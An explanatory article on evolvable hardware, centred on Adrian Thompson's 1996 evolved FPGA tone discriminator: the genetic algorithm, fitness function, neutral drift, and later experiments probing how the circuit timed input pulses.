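# Evolved circuits that exploited unmodelled analog physics: the tone discriminator, the evolved radio and the search for portable designs

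## Logic gates as analog devices, and evolution on real chips

Evolvable hardware is a branch of electronics in which a search program modelled on natural selection, rather than an engineer, designs circuits. The program generates circuits, scores them on a task, and makes new ones by altering the better scorers. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran such a search on a real reprogrammable chip and obtained a circuit that told two tones apart without a clock. A few years later Paul Layzell, in work reported with Jon Bird, searched for transistor circuits that oscillate and found that some of the high scorers were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Both results depended on physical behaviour that engineers can normally leave out of their models because of the way they use logic gates.

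### Why a logic gate passes for a digital device

A logic gate is a small group of transistors whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. The simplest is the inverter, which gives a low output for a high input and a high output for a low one. In CMOS, the usual chip technology, an inverter has two transistors, one that pulls the output up towards the supply voltage and one that pulls it down towards zero.

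The same pair is also an amplifier, and Mercer and Miclaus (2021) teach it as one in *ADALM2000 Activity*. In a project for the University of New Mexico's analog electronics course, *ECE 523/421* (2025), students must add a feedback resistor to a digital inverter on a 5-volt supply and reach a gain of 60. Gain is the change in output voltage divided by the change in input voltage. At a gain of 60, a shift of about 0.08 volts at the input would move the output across the full five volts. Outside that narrow band, the output stays close to one limit or the other, which engineers call saturation, and digital electronics uses these two saturated states as 0 and 1.

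The digital abstraction describes a circuit purely in terms of 0s and 1s. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* describes an inverter for which an output of 0.5 volts or less counts as 0 and an output of 3.5 volts or more counts as 1. The limits for inputs are looser, at 1 volt and 3 volts. These half-volt differences are noise margins, so a disturbance of up to half a volt on the connecting wire leaves the bit intact. Input voltages between 1 and 3 volts fall in a forbidden zone, where the designer guarantees nothing about the output.

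Gain makes this possible. The gap between a valid 0 and a valid 1 is two volts at the input and three at the output, so somewhere in the middle the output has to change faster than the input. Each gate therefore pushes a slightly wrong voltage back towards its proper limit, whereas in a chain of analog stages the small errors would add up.

The description holds only if designers follow certain rules. They must allow for each gate's propagation delay, the time between a change at the input and a valid voltage at the output, because until then the output can be at any voltage. They must also avoid closed loops of gates. In a circuit without loops, a designer can work out each gate's value in order and add up the delays along the longest path to find when the circuit has settled.

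Memory needs loops, so designers confine them to storage elements called registers, which copy their input at each clock tick and hold it until the next. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) describes what happens when a simpler storage element stays open too long: the new value runs round the loop and keeps changing. To prevent this, according to another MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, designers make the clock period longer than the delay of the slowest path between registers plus the short time a register needs a steady input, so that transients die away before each tick.

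### What a ring of inverters does

If a designer ignores the rule against loops and connects three inverters in a ring, no set of Boolean values can satisfy the circuit, because each output would have to equal its own opposite. If the first output is 0, the second becomes 1 and the third becomes 0. The third feeds the first, which must then become 1, and the change travels round the ring again.

The physical ring simply oscillates. According to IEEE's *Ring oscillators*, any odd number of inverters in a loop will do this, with a period of about twice the total delay. For N inverters with a delay of t each, the frequency is

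f = 1 / (2Nt)

so a ring of three runs at 1/(6t). IEEE's *Ring generators* gives delays of tens of picoseconds for a five-inverter ring in a 65-nanometre process; at 40 picoseconds each, the ring would run at 2.5 gigahertz.

That number comes from the delay, not the logic diagram, and the delay varies with the supply voltage, the temperature and the exact dimensions of the transistors. Shakshat Virtual Lab, an online teaching laboratory, says the main problem with the design is this strong dependence on nearly every manufacturing parameter and operating condition. The ring will generally run at slightly different speeds on two chips made to the same plan.

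Loops can also bring back intermediate voltages. Two inverters in a ring have two stable states, which is why they serve as memory. Between these is a metastable balance point, where the slightest disturbance tips the pair into one of the stable states. A single inverter with a resistor from its output back to its input instead settles at an intermediate voltage, where its gain is highest. The New Mexico students rely on this to turn a logic gate into an amplifier.

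### Rewritable chips and one generation of a genetic algorithm

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit the user can rewrite. It contains an array of cells, each able to perform any of several small logic functions, and wires that can join the cells in many ways. Electronic switches select the functions and connections, and bits in an on-chip memory set the switches. Four bits, for example, are enough to choose among the 16 possible logic functions of two inputs. The full string of bits is called the configuration, or bitstream. In *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, Thompson proposed treating this string as a genotype, the inherited description on which mutation and selection act.

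A genetic algorithm keeps a population of such strings. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) used a population of 30 in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*. To run one generation of their algorithm on an FPGA, a computer would write the first string into the configuration memory, and the chip would become the circuit that the string specifies. Instruments would measure the circuit's response to test signals, and a fitness function, a formula chosen by the experimenter, would turn the measurement into a score. The computer would repeat this for the other 29 strings, and this testing would take up nearly all the running time.

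To select parents, the computer discards the five lowest scorers and ranks the other 25, giving the best a weight of 20, the worst a weight of 1 and the rest evenly spaced weights in between. Because the weights depend on rank, the best string has the same advantage however large its lead. It passes unchanged into the next generation. To fill the remaining places, the computer draws parents at random in proportion to their weights. Seven times in ten it recombines two parents, cutting both strings at the same point and joining the front of one to the back of the other. It then mutates the new strings by flipping each bit with a small probability, and the next round of measurement begins.

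The mutation rate needs some care. If it is too low, the search stalls at the best design found so far. If it is too high, copying errors destroy good strings faster than selection can multiply them. Thompson and colleagues took an estimate of the upper limit from Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster's work on molecular evolution:

m = ln(σ) / l

Here m is the probability of flipping any one bit, l is the length of the string, and σ is the factor by which selection favours the best string over the rest. The formula assumes an infinite population without recombination. For σ between 2 and 20, the limit is between 0.7 and 3 flips per string, and the Sussex experiments used about one flip per string.

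### On the chip or in simulation, with or without the rules

Hugo de Garis, an early researcher in the field, coined the terms intrinsic and extrinsic evolution for the two ways of scoring a circuit. In intrinsic evolution, every candidate runs on real hardware. In extrinsic evolution, a simulator scores the candidates, and only the finished design goes onto a chip. Either method can be unconstrained, meaning that the search does not have to follow the designer's rules. Candidates may then contain free-running loops, and they need not have a clock or be divided into modules.

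Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware* describes early work at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, that was both extrinsic and constrained. The chip could be rewritten only about ten thousand times, so the researchers scored circuits in a logic simulator. They also banned feedback so that the chip would behave as the simulator predicted. Constrained circuits can also be scored on real hardware, but Thompson and colleagues saw no benefit in evolving a fully clocked controller that way, since a software version would behave identically. Unmodelled physics can affect the score only if the circuit runs on a physical device and the design rules allow that physics to influence the circuit's behaviour.

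### The 1995 argument for removing constraints

Engineers accept the rules because they could not otherwise reason about a large circuit. Thompson explains in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* that without them, a designer would need coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon, and would have to consider them at every stage of the work. Designers instead split the system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts may interact, and repeat the procedure at higher levels.

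Thompson, Harvey and Husbands argued that these restrictions exist to keep the designer's model accurate. If the model leaves out transients, the designer has to add something, such as a clock, to stop transients from affecting the result. A genetic algorithm that tests real circuits needs no such model. It changes some bits and scores the resulting circuit, so an improvement from stray capacitance between two wires counts as much as one from a logic function. The search can therefore include any circuit the chip can physically form, a far larger set than the circuits a designer can analyse.

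This shows that the search can work without the rules. It may not work better without them, because a larger space also contains more useless circuits. The biologist Günter Wagner had argued that evolution itself needs a form of modularity, since a mutation that disturbs everything at once leaves no part free to improve on its own. Thompson and colleagues accepted that this might also be true of circuits, but left the question open. They pointed out that Wagner's modules are separable aspects of behaviour, which need not correspond to separate regions of a chip.

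Speed was a more practical difficulty, because gates switch in nanoseconds while a robot's motors respond over milliseconds or longer. To find out whether fast parts could produce slow behaviour without a clock, the group simulated 100 logic gates, each with a fixed random delay of 1 to 5 nanoseconds. The search could set each gate's function and connect any gate to any other. The target was a 1 kilohertz square wave, and fitness was the reciprocal of the average timing error.

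The best circuit in the first generation oscillated at about 18 megahertz. By generation 40 the best was producing regular spikes at about 4 kilohertz, and scores were still rising when the group stopped the run because it was using too much processor time. The circuit had missed both the target frequency and the square shape, but it had lowered the output frequency by a factor of about 4,500. It did this through beating, in which two trains of spikes at slightly different frequencies coincide at a rate equal to the difference between them. The effect involved the whole network of 68 connected gates, and the group could find no significant modules in it.

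The group then gave the simulated gates new random delays, and the circuit did no better than one generated at random. It had come to depend on the delays present during its evolution. The group expected evolution on a real chip to exploit cross-talk, parasitic capacitance and other low-level properties in the same way, producing circuits sensitive to any change in them. The simulation included no analog effect other than delay, so the prediction about the other properties was untested.

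### A robot controller with an optional clock

The first hardware test came in the same year. "Mr Chips" was a two-wheeled robot, 63 centimetres tall, that had to stay away from the walls of an empty arena measuring 2.9 by 4.2 metres. It had one sonar pointing left and another pointing right. A conventional controller would time the sonar echoes, pass the times to a clocked central unit as binary numbers, and convert the unit's output into pulses for the motors. Thompson removed the timing and conversion stages, so the raw echo pulses went straight into the evolving circuit and its outputs drove the motors directly.

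The circuit was a memory chip used as a lookup table. *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* (Thompson, 1995) explains that four signals selected an entry. Two came from the sonar lines and two were outputs fed back from the table. Evolution could change all 32 bits of the table, which had sixteen two-bit entries, and could set the clock's frequency from about 2 hertz to several kilohertz. For each signal, one further bit determined whether it was synchronized to the clock or passed straight through.

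Scoring used the real circuit and the real motors, but the wheels spun in the air while a computer calculated where the robot would have gone and synthesised the matching echoes. Fitness rewarded closeness to the centre of the arena and penalised standing still. Each candidate had four 30-second trials, and only the worst counted. After 35 generations the robot avoided the walls well, and the behaviour carried over to the real arena. One controller that Thompson analysed used a 9-hertz clock, about twice the rate of the sonar pulses, with some signals clocked and others free-running.

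Control runs tested whether freedom over timing mattered. Three runs with every signal forced to follow the clock failed to produce a working controller. Three runs with every signal free-running each produced a recognisable wall-avoider, but Thompson and colleagues judged these much inferior to the controllers that could mix the two. Six runs are few, but they suggest that evolution did best when it could choose which signals to clock. They don't show how much the controller depended on finer analog effects, because mixing clocked and unclocked signals would widen the range of possible behaviour even with ideal gates.

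In a further experiment, Thompson permanently fixed one of the 32 memory bits at the wrong value. The population's scores dropped sharply, then recovered within ten generations. He suggested that the same procedure could help when moving an evolved circuit to different hardware with its own defects. The controller's logic amounted to only two four-input gates, whereas an FPGA offered hundreds of cells, and evolution could also change the wiring between them.

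## How the tone discriminator was evolved

For the first evolutionary search on an FPGA, Thompson chose a task that involved timing. The circuit would receive a square wave, a signal that alternates abruptly between two voltages, at either 1 kilohertz or 10 kilohertz. It had to hold its single output at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other, and switch as soon as the input changed. He saw this as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing, and thought such a circuit might, for example, decode data sent down a telephone line as changes of frequency.

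### Slow tones and fast cells

A clock would have made the task trivial, because a conventional circuit could count the ticks between one rising edge of the wave and the next, and would find ten times as many for the slower tone. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also have worked, because the capacitor takes a known time to charge. Thompson allowed neither, which left the search with only 100 logic cells. Each cell responds to an input change in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the two waves repeat every 1 millisecond and every 0.1 milliseconds.

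Simple arrangements of such cells are far too fast. If all 100 were connected in a single chain, a change at one end would reach the other within half a microsecond, but even the faster tone stays at each voltage for 50 microseconds. A ring of 99 inverters with a delay of 5 nanoseconds each would oscillate at about 1 megahertz, a hundred times the frequency of the faster tone. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a magazine article about the Sussex laboratory, Taubes compared the task to telling a year from a decade using only the second hand of a watch, without counting. According to Thompson, many people thought it could not be done.

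### The chip and its 1,800 bits

The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which was not yet on general sale, so Thompson worked with a test version. The chip has a 64 by 64 grid of cells. He gave the search a 10 by 10 corner and set the other cells to produce constant values. The chip also has longer wires that span 4, 16 or 64 cells, but he did not use them. Each cell could therefore exchange signals only with its neighbours to the north, east, south and west.

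Each cell has a central function unit with up to three inputs, each of which can come from any of the four neighbours. The unit can compute any logic function of two inputs or act as a multiplexer, a switch in which one signal selects which of two others gets through. Each of the cell's four sides has an output that carries either the function unit's result or the signal arriving at one of the other three sides. A cell can thus compute something for its northern neighbour while passing an unrelated signal from west to east.

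Each cell takes 18 bits to describe. Each of its four outputs needs two bits to choose among four sources, which leaves ten bits for the function unit. Thompson used the 1,800-bit string describing all hundred cells directly as the genotype. The string lists the cells from left to right along each row, starting with the bottom row, so when the algorithm recombines two strings, the child gets the lower rows of one parent's circuit and the upper rows of the other's. Thompson fixed the positions of the input and output beforehand.

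There are about 10^542 strings of this length, and all of them are safe to load. Every internal connection on the XC6216 runs in one direction only, so no configuration can wire two outputs together and damage the chip. Thompson could therefore test any string without checking it first.

### Breeding and testing

The algorithm was close to the one the Sussex group had used in 1995, but with a population of 50 instead of 30. The initial strings were random. As before, the best string of each generation survived unchanged (elitism). The computer bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the top string had twice as many offspring on average as a string in the middle of the ranking. It recombined parents with probability 0.7 and then mutated the result, flipping an average of 2.7 bits per string. At that rate, about one new string in fifteen is not mutated.

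A desktop PC ran the algorithm. The FPGA sat on a card inside the PC, together with a microcontroller that generated the tones and an analog integrator, a circuit that adds up a voltage over time. To test a candidate, the PC reset the FPGA to clear anything left by the previous circuit, then loaded the 1,800 bits and enabled the chip. The microcontroller played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, with no gaps between them. It shuffled the order for every test so that a circuit could not gain anything by changing its output on a fixed schedule. The exact frequencies, chosen for convenience, were 1.042 and 10.416 kilohertz.

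Each test took five seconds, and testing accounted for almost all of the running time. Testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations takes about 14 and a half days, and Thompson says the whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which he worked on a different project. He did not know whether shorter tests would have been enough. His rule was to make each test just accurate enough that noise would not hide the small improvements on which selection depends.

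### The fitness function

At the end of each tone, the PC recorded the integrator's reading, which was proportional to the average output voltage during that half second. It then combined the ten readings into a score:

fitness = 1/10 × | k1 × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k2 × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

k1 = 1/30,730.746 and k2 = 1/30,527.973

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a circuit scores well if its average outputs for the two tones are far apart, whichever is higher.

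The constants k1 and k2 ensure that circuits that merely copy their input to their output score zero. A square wave spends half its time at each voltage, so a copy should average 2.5 volts at either frequency, but in practice the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two waves. Thompson measured the difference and chose constants to cancel it. Judging from their values, a copied 1 kHz tone appears to have given a reading of about 30,731 and a copied 10 kHz tone about 30,528, a difference of 0.7 per cent.

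Without the correction, a copying circuit would have scored about a third of one per cent of the maximum. Selection was by rank, so even a lead that small would have counted as much as a large one. Copying circuits are also easy to find, since they need only an unbroken path from input to output. Thompson found that with k1 and k2 both set to 1, the search got stuck on copying circuits, a local optimum where small changes did not produce anything that scored higher.

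The same constants can be used to estimate other scores. If a copied tone gives a reading of about 30,700, a steady 5 volts should give about twice that. If a circuit holds 5 volts during the five 1 kHz tones and 0 volts during the 10 kHz tones, each 1 kHz reading contributes 2 after multiplication by k1. These five readings add up to 10, the 10 kHz readings add nothing, and multiplying by 1/10 gives a score of 1.

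| Output during 1 kHz tones | Output during 10 kHz tones | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | Copy of the input | 0 |
| Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V | 0.007 |
| Steady 5 V | Copy of the input | 0.5 |
| Steady 5 V | Steady 0 V | 1 |
| Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V | 1 |

These figures use the factor of 1/10 that Thompson's paper gives. But the paper's graph of fitness over the run has a scale that goes up to 2. A factor of 1/5 would double every score and fit the graph, so the printed factor may be an error. Either factor would have led to the same search, because doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

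### Why the score had to be an average

In earlier experiments, Thompson had scored circuits only by whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1. Those experiments failed. He concluded that the test has to let circuits progress through a series of very small improvements, and that devising such a test can be hard.

Suppose a mutation lowers a copying circuit's high output voltage from 5 volts to 4.9, but only when the input is at 10 kilohertz. The output still counts as a 1 because 4.9 volts is above the threshold, but the average output for the 10 kHz tones falls by 0.05 volts. This is one hundredth of the difference that a perfect circuit would achieve. If the noise is smaller than that, the circuit moves up the ranking and leaves more offspring.

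The integrator was precise enough to register changes of this size. It divided each half-second tone into 256 short intervals, took an eight-bit reading of each, and added the readings to give a 16-bit total. Thompson told Taubes that nearly all the early circuits would be useless, so the test had to show when one performed "slightly less abysmally than the next".

Scoring the average output voltage also affected what kind of circuit could evolve. A score based on the threshold would have treated the output as digital from the start, whereas the integrator counted any voltage between 0 and 5, including those in the forbidden zone. The formula still pushed the output towards digital behaviour in the end, because the highest possible score required a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other.

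### From a constant voltage to a clean switch

Thompson kept an oscilloscope connected to the output pin and photographed the best circuit's response at intervals. In the first, random generation, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. He attributed its score, slightly above zero, to noise. Such a circuit would score about 0.007 even without noise, because the constants in the formula give zero to a circuit that copies its input but not quite zero to one with a steady output. Either way, no circuit in the first generation could tell the tones apart at all.

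By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input, but the oscilloscope trace was blurred and thickened during the high part of the wave. The output there was oscillating faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1, so it made only small swings around a voltage slightly below the normal high level. An exact copy would have scored zero, so the circuit's score probably came from imperfections like this. A test based on the logic threshold would have missed a dip that small. A hundred generations later, the output looked much the same, with occasional brief drops to 0 volts.

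By generation 650, the output stayed high with a 1-kilohertz input, apart from occasional low pulses and a faint trace of the input wave. At 10 kilohertz, the output still copied the input. By generation 1,100, the response to the slower tone was an almost perfect 5 volts, but the response to the faster one remained poor. A circuit like this scores about half the maximum, as the third row of the table shows, and it cannot do much better until its average output at 10 kilohertz falls below 2.5 volts.

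By generation 1,400, the tidy response to the 1 kHz tone had gone. The output was now mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with irregular waveforms for both. Because the score depends only on the average voltages, a less tidy output could still score higher. For example, an output that averages 4 volts for one tone and 1 volt for the other has a gap of 3 volts. A steady 5 volts for one tone and a clean copy of the other, which averages 2.5 volts, has a gap of only 2.5 volts.

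The irregular behaviour improved gradually over the next thousand generations. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells were logic gates, but they now acted as a network of high-gain amplifiers with many feedback loops, and their voltages could vary continuously. The chip's designers had meant the gates to be digital, but the algorithm did not include that constraint and the score did not penalise other uses.

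By generation 2,800 the output was nearly right, except for rapid glitches during the 10 kHz tone. It had also reversed, and was now low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. The formula allows this because it ignores the sign of the difference between the two averages. Thompson chose this deliberately, reasoning that a problem with more acceptable solutions is easier to solve. The reversal probably happened in a single jump, perhaps when a mutation added or removed an inversion near the output, because a gradual reversal would have passed through a stage where the two averages were equal and the score was zero. Thompson's graphs also show unusual changes in the population around generation 2,660, between the photographs taken before and after the reversal, but he does not say whether these changes are connected to it.

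The photograph from generation 3,500 shows the desired behaviour. Occasional spikes remained, too rare to appear in the picture, but they had disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson ran the search for roughly another thousand generations, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. Its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts, with no visible delay, when the input changed from one tone to the other.

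### A population of close relatives

The graphs also show that the 50 strings became very similar before fitness began to rise, which textbook accounts of genetic algorithms would not predict. Thompson measured the population's variety by counting the positions at which each pair of strings differed, known as the Hamming distance, and averaging over all pairs. Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ at about 900 positions, so the average started near 900. It then fell steeply, and Thompson called the resulting population a genetically converged "species".

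Almost all of the improvement in this run came after the population had converged. On the conventional view, a genetic algorithm makes progress by combining good pieces from different parents, so the search should stall once convergence has made the parents nearly identical.

Inman Harvey, Thompson's colleague at Sussex, had developed a theory for this situation, the Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithm (SAGA). In SAGA, a converged population is the normal state of a long search, and mutation supplies most of the new variation. The approach suited hardware, where the number of components may not be fixed in advance. Thompson and colleagues had argued in 1995 that standard genetic algorithms are generally a poor choice in such cases. In this experiment, a circuit could use up to 100 cells, the number in its corner of the chip.

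Harvey and Thompson analysed the population in a companion paper, *Through the Labyrinth Evolution Finds a Way: A Silicon Ridge* (1996). The ridge is part of an imagined landscape in which every possible string is a place and its fitness is the height of the ground. A population on an isolated peak is stuck, since every small step leads downhill. But many mutations are neutral, changing the string but not its fitness, and a series of them forms a level path. Harvey's former research page, *Inman Harvey*, describes neutral networks as these pathways, or as ridges that run all the way through a fitness landscape. The page also links to a film of the population moving through the space of strings, shown as a cluster with a tail marking where it has recently been.

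On an FPGA, neutral mutations could come from cells whose output nothing in the circuit uses. Mutations can change such a cell's function repeatedly without affecting the score. A later mutation may connect the cell to the rest of the circuit, and its effect will depend on the cell's function at that time. A connection that might have ruined the circuit a hundred generations earlier might now improve it.

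A string of 1,800 bits has 1,800 neighbours that differ from it by one flip. At 49 new strings per generation, a population that never moved could in principle test that many neighbours in 37 generations, and would then have to wait for a lucky combination of two or more flips. After a single neutral mutation, all but one of the new string's neighbours are two flips away from the old string. Most of them behave just as the old neighbours did, because the neutral bit doesn't affect the other change, but the few exceptions give the search something new to try. The 50 strings can therefore stay similar to one another while the population moves far from where it started.

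Neutrality may also explain how the population withstood its mutation rate. Thompson chose 2.7 flips per string, partly from Harvey's theory and partly by experiment. That is well above Eigen and Schuster's limit of about 0.7 flips for a two-to-one advantage, but their limit assumes that every flip does damage. If three flips in four were neutral, only about 0.7 of the 2.7 would be harmful. Elitism also protected the population, because the best string always survived without mutation.

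Neutral drift does not by itself make improvement more likely. Smith, Husbands and O'Shea, also at Sussex, studied a long period without improvement in another search. They found no sign that the population became better able to produce fitter offspring during that time, and concluded that it was not doing anything useful while it drifted. This is compatible with Harvey's account, in which drift is random and helps only by changing which strings are within reach. It counts against the stronger idea that a population becomes more likely to improve as it drifts.

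Thompson suggested that neutrality may explain why the final circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells available to it. In algorithms like this one, populations can drift towards strings that mutations are less likely to harm, because the offspring of such strings more often keep their parents' fitness. A circuit could become less vulnerable to mutations by depending on fewer cells.

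## How the evolved circuit measured time, and what the unconnected cells did

Thompson found the figure of 32 cells by analysing the final circuit. Its wiring had many feedback paths and no visible modules. The lack of modules did not surprise him, because the way the string described the chip did not favour them.

### Pruning and clamping

He began with the circuit diagram, tracing every route through wires and function units to the output and deleting any cell or wire that was not on one. Some cells computed a function that logically ignores one of its inputs. He still counted that input as a possible influence, because he did not know exactly how function units behave inside unclocked feedback loops. About half of the cells and wires remained.

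The next step was to clamp cells on the chip, fixing a cell's output at a constant value to test whether the circuit needed that cell. Each function unit on the XC6216 contains a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that the search had not used. The PC could write a bit into the flip-flop, protect it against change, and make the cell output that bit instead of its computed result. A clamped cell still had power and still let through signals that were only crossing it.

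A program chose a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and measured the circuit's fitness. If the fitness fell, the program restored the cell. Otherwise, it left the clamp in place while it tested other cells.

These tests ran longer than the ones used during evolution, because the damage from a clamp could be very slight. Even so, the program made mistakes in the top-left corner of the array. Clamping any one cell there lowered the fitness by too little to detect, so the program accepted each clamp, and together they made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson dealt with these cells by hand. He compared several runs of the program, added a clamp, and watched the oscilloscope for several minutes in case the clamp caused an occasional spike.

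He could not clamp any of the remaining 32 cells without harming the circuit's performance. These cells were the smallest working core that the procedure found, but which cells ended up in it could depend on the order of clamping. If two cells can replace each other, the program will treat the one it clamps first as unnecessary and the other as essential.

### The grey cells

Several of the 32 cells had no signal path to the output, so tracing had already eliminated them. Yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson clamped them. He shaded these cells grey in his diagram.

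Some grey cells mattered more than others. Clamping one in the top-left corner had only a small effect, either adding unwanted pulses to the output or briefly delaying its response to a change of tone. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit. No neighbour used the result of that cell's function, but two signals that the circuit needed passed through the cell.

Thompson concluded that the grey cells must be affecting their immediate neighbours by some means other than the normal wires. He suggested two possibilities, both of which were still guesses in 1996. One was the power-supply wiring that the cells share, because a cell draws a brief current when it switches, which can slightly lower the voltage available nearby. The other was electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing voltage or current in one conductor disturbs another beside it.

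### Reading the circuit as logic

A year later, the mechanism was still unclear. In the *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, Davidson (1997) reported that Thompson believed the feedback loops produced altered and delayed copies of the input, which then interfered with the original. "But really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works," Thompson added. This was partly because the FPGA gave him only digital access to its internal signals, so he could not measure their voltages.

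In 1999 Thompson and Layzell published an analysis that explained most of the mechanism, and they compared the work to neuroscience. Engineers can usually understand a machine through the job its designer gave each part, but an evolved circuit may have no such division of labour. Watching it do its normal task reveals little about how it works inside, because any circuit that does the task well will look much the same from outside. Thompson and Layzell therefore studied it under conditions it had not encountered during evolution.

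They first raised the input frequency gradually from 1 to 10 kilohertz. The output started low, then began to alternate rapidly between low and high. It spent more time high as the frequency rose, and eventually stayed there. Thompson had already measured the output at the temperature of the original run and found a steady 0 volts below about 1.6 kilohertz and a steady 5 volts above about 4.5 kilohertz. Between those frequencies, the output switched between the two levels and did not settle at an intermediate voltage.

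This two-valued behaviour suggested that logic might explain at least part of the circuit. Thompson and Layzell provisionally assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and redrew the configuration as a logic diagram. It contained several unclocked loops, which break the digital design rules, so logic was unlikely to be the full explanation. But it also contained many gates that can block a loop. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0, and an OR gate outputs 1 whenever one of its inputs is 1. If a loop runs through such a gate and the gate's other input forces its output, no signal can travel round the loop.

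Thompson and Layzell divided the diagram into three parts, A, B and C. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of these blocking gates breaks every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in both parts settle at fixed values and stay there until the input falls.

Part C has its own loop, built around a multiplexer, and the circuit's output comes from this loop. While part B is static, the multiplexer selects its own output, delayed by about 9 nanoseconds and inverted an even number of times. Like a ring of two inverters, this loop can hold either a 0 or a 1. It can also oscillate, at least briefly, but it is most stable at a constant value. Part C therefore serves as a one-bit memory that keeps the output steady between decisions.

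### A decision made after the pulse

Thompson and Layzell noticed that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. They then tried single pulses instead of continuous tones. The evolutionary tests had not required the circuit to handle single pulses, but it responded correctly to them. A short pulse switched the output from low to high, and further short pulses left it high. One long pulse brought it back to low.

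The circuit therefore measured the width of each high pulse and did not need to compare several cycles of the wave. The width of the low periods made no difference, and as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side was enough to mark off a pulse.

Each pulse lasts half a cycle, which is about 500 microseconds in the slower tone and 50 in the faster one. (The online text of the 1999 article gives both figures in milliseconds, which must be a slip, since a full cycle of the slower tone takes only one millisecond.) The frequency limits that Thompson measured correspond to pulses of about 310 and 110 microseconds. Pulses longer than about 310 microseconds gave a low output, and those shorter than about 110 gave a high one. For widths in between, the output varied from one pulse to the next.

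The table follows the circuit through one cycle.

| Stage | Parts A and B | Part C and the output |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 ns after the input rises | Loops break and gates settle | Output keeps its previous value |
| Rest of the pulse, about 50 or 500 µs | Static | Static |
| First 200 ns after the input falls | Loops are free and part A oscillates | Output may oscillate briefly, then settles at the correct value |
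| Rest of the low period | Oscillation can continue | Output stays constant |

The second row was puzzling. If every gate is static from 20 nanoseconds after the pulse rises until it falls, the logic is in the same state at the end of a short pulse as at the end of a long one. Yet the outputs differ 200 nanoseconds later. Thompson and Layzell called it astonishing that the circuit could distinguish pulse lengths "despite being completely inactive during" the pulse.

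### Looking for hidden activity

The simplest explanation would have been that the logic diagram was misleading and part of the circuit was still active during the pulse. In the Sussex group's 1995 simulation, fast gates had produced a slow rhythm through beating, and faint oscillations inside the chip might have been doing the same. Thompson and Layzell checked for such oscillations in several ways.

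They measured the power consumption of the whole chip. CMOS circuits draw power mainly when their voltages change, so continuing activity should have increased consumption. During the pulse, consumption returned to its resting level, although the measurement might have missed a very weak signal in a single loop.

They also looked at signals one at a time by routing each to an external pin. The extra wiring sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still telling the pulses apart. None of these signals changed during a pulse.

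That left the possibility of glitches, pulses so short that they would die out before reaching the pin but might still circulate inside the array. Thompson and Layzell designed a glitch catcher by hand, using two cells of the FPGA to make what was essentially a flip-flop that a passing glitch would trip. A glitch strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds should have triggered it, but the catcher detected nothing in any of the loops.

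They then tried to reproduce the circuit in PSPICE, a circuit simulation program, using a wide range of delays and parasitic capacitances. The simulated circuit never distinguished the pulses, but it did become static within a few tens of nanoseconds of the input rising, which agreed with the logic diagram and the measurements on the chip.

Finally, because the FPGA's gates are made from multiplexers, they built the circuit from separate CMOS multiplexer chips and matched the relative delays. They could not get this version to work either, and it never showed any internal activity during a pulse.

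Together, the failures of the simulation and the rebuilt circuit make it unlikely that the logic and its delays were enough to measure the pulse. Something about how the FPGA implemented the circuit probably mattered too, but neither failure shows what it was. The simulation included only the effects in its model, and rebuilding the circuit changed almost everything about the physical medium at once.

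Thompson and Layzell also ruled out metastability, in which a loop lingers near its balance point, and self-heating, neither of which would have needed ongoing signals to measure time. Gates warm up when they switch and cool when idle, so the temperature of the silicon could in principle have indicated how long the circuit had been at rest.

### The first ancestor that could tell the tones apart

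Thompson and Layzell also looked for clues in the evolutionary run, going back to the first circuit that responded to the input frequency at all. Its output was steadily low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Both oscillations were stable and long-lasting. The circuit's immediate predecessor could not discriminate and always oscillated at the lower frequency.

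These two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations that separated them had changed details such as the source of an input that a cell's function did not use. Such a change has no effect in a logic diagram, but on the chip it connects a different wire to a set of transistors, which could slightly alter the capacitance or coupling around them.

The comparison also gave Thompson and Layzell another reason to reject circulating glitches as the timing mechanism. The feedback loops were implemented identically in both circuits. If glitches running round a loop had measured the pulse, one would expect the new ability to have come from a change to a loop.

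This ancestor may have resembled the circuit that Thompson photographed at generation 220, whose output oscillated rapidly during the high part of the wave. If the two oscillations had slightly different average voltages, the ancestor would have scored slightly higher on the fitness function than circuits with only one. Selection could then have enlarged the difference over later generations.

### What carried the pulse length

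The final circuit still had two oscillations, but they were now inside part A. When the input falls, the gates blocking the loops release them, and part A begins to oscillate in one of the two ways. The two oscillations differ in their first 100 nanoseconds, and parts B and C use that difference to set the output. The loop in part C then holds the result, even while the rest of the circuit keeps oscillating. Thompson and Layzell understood how B and C did this and reproduced it in simulation.

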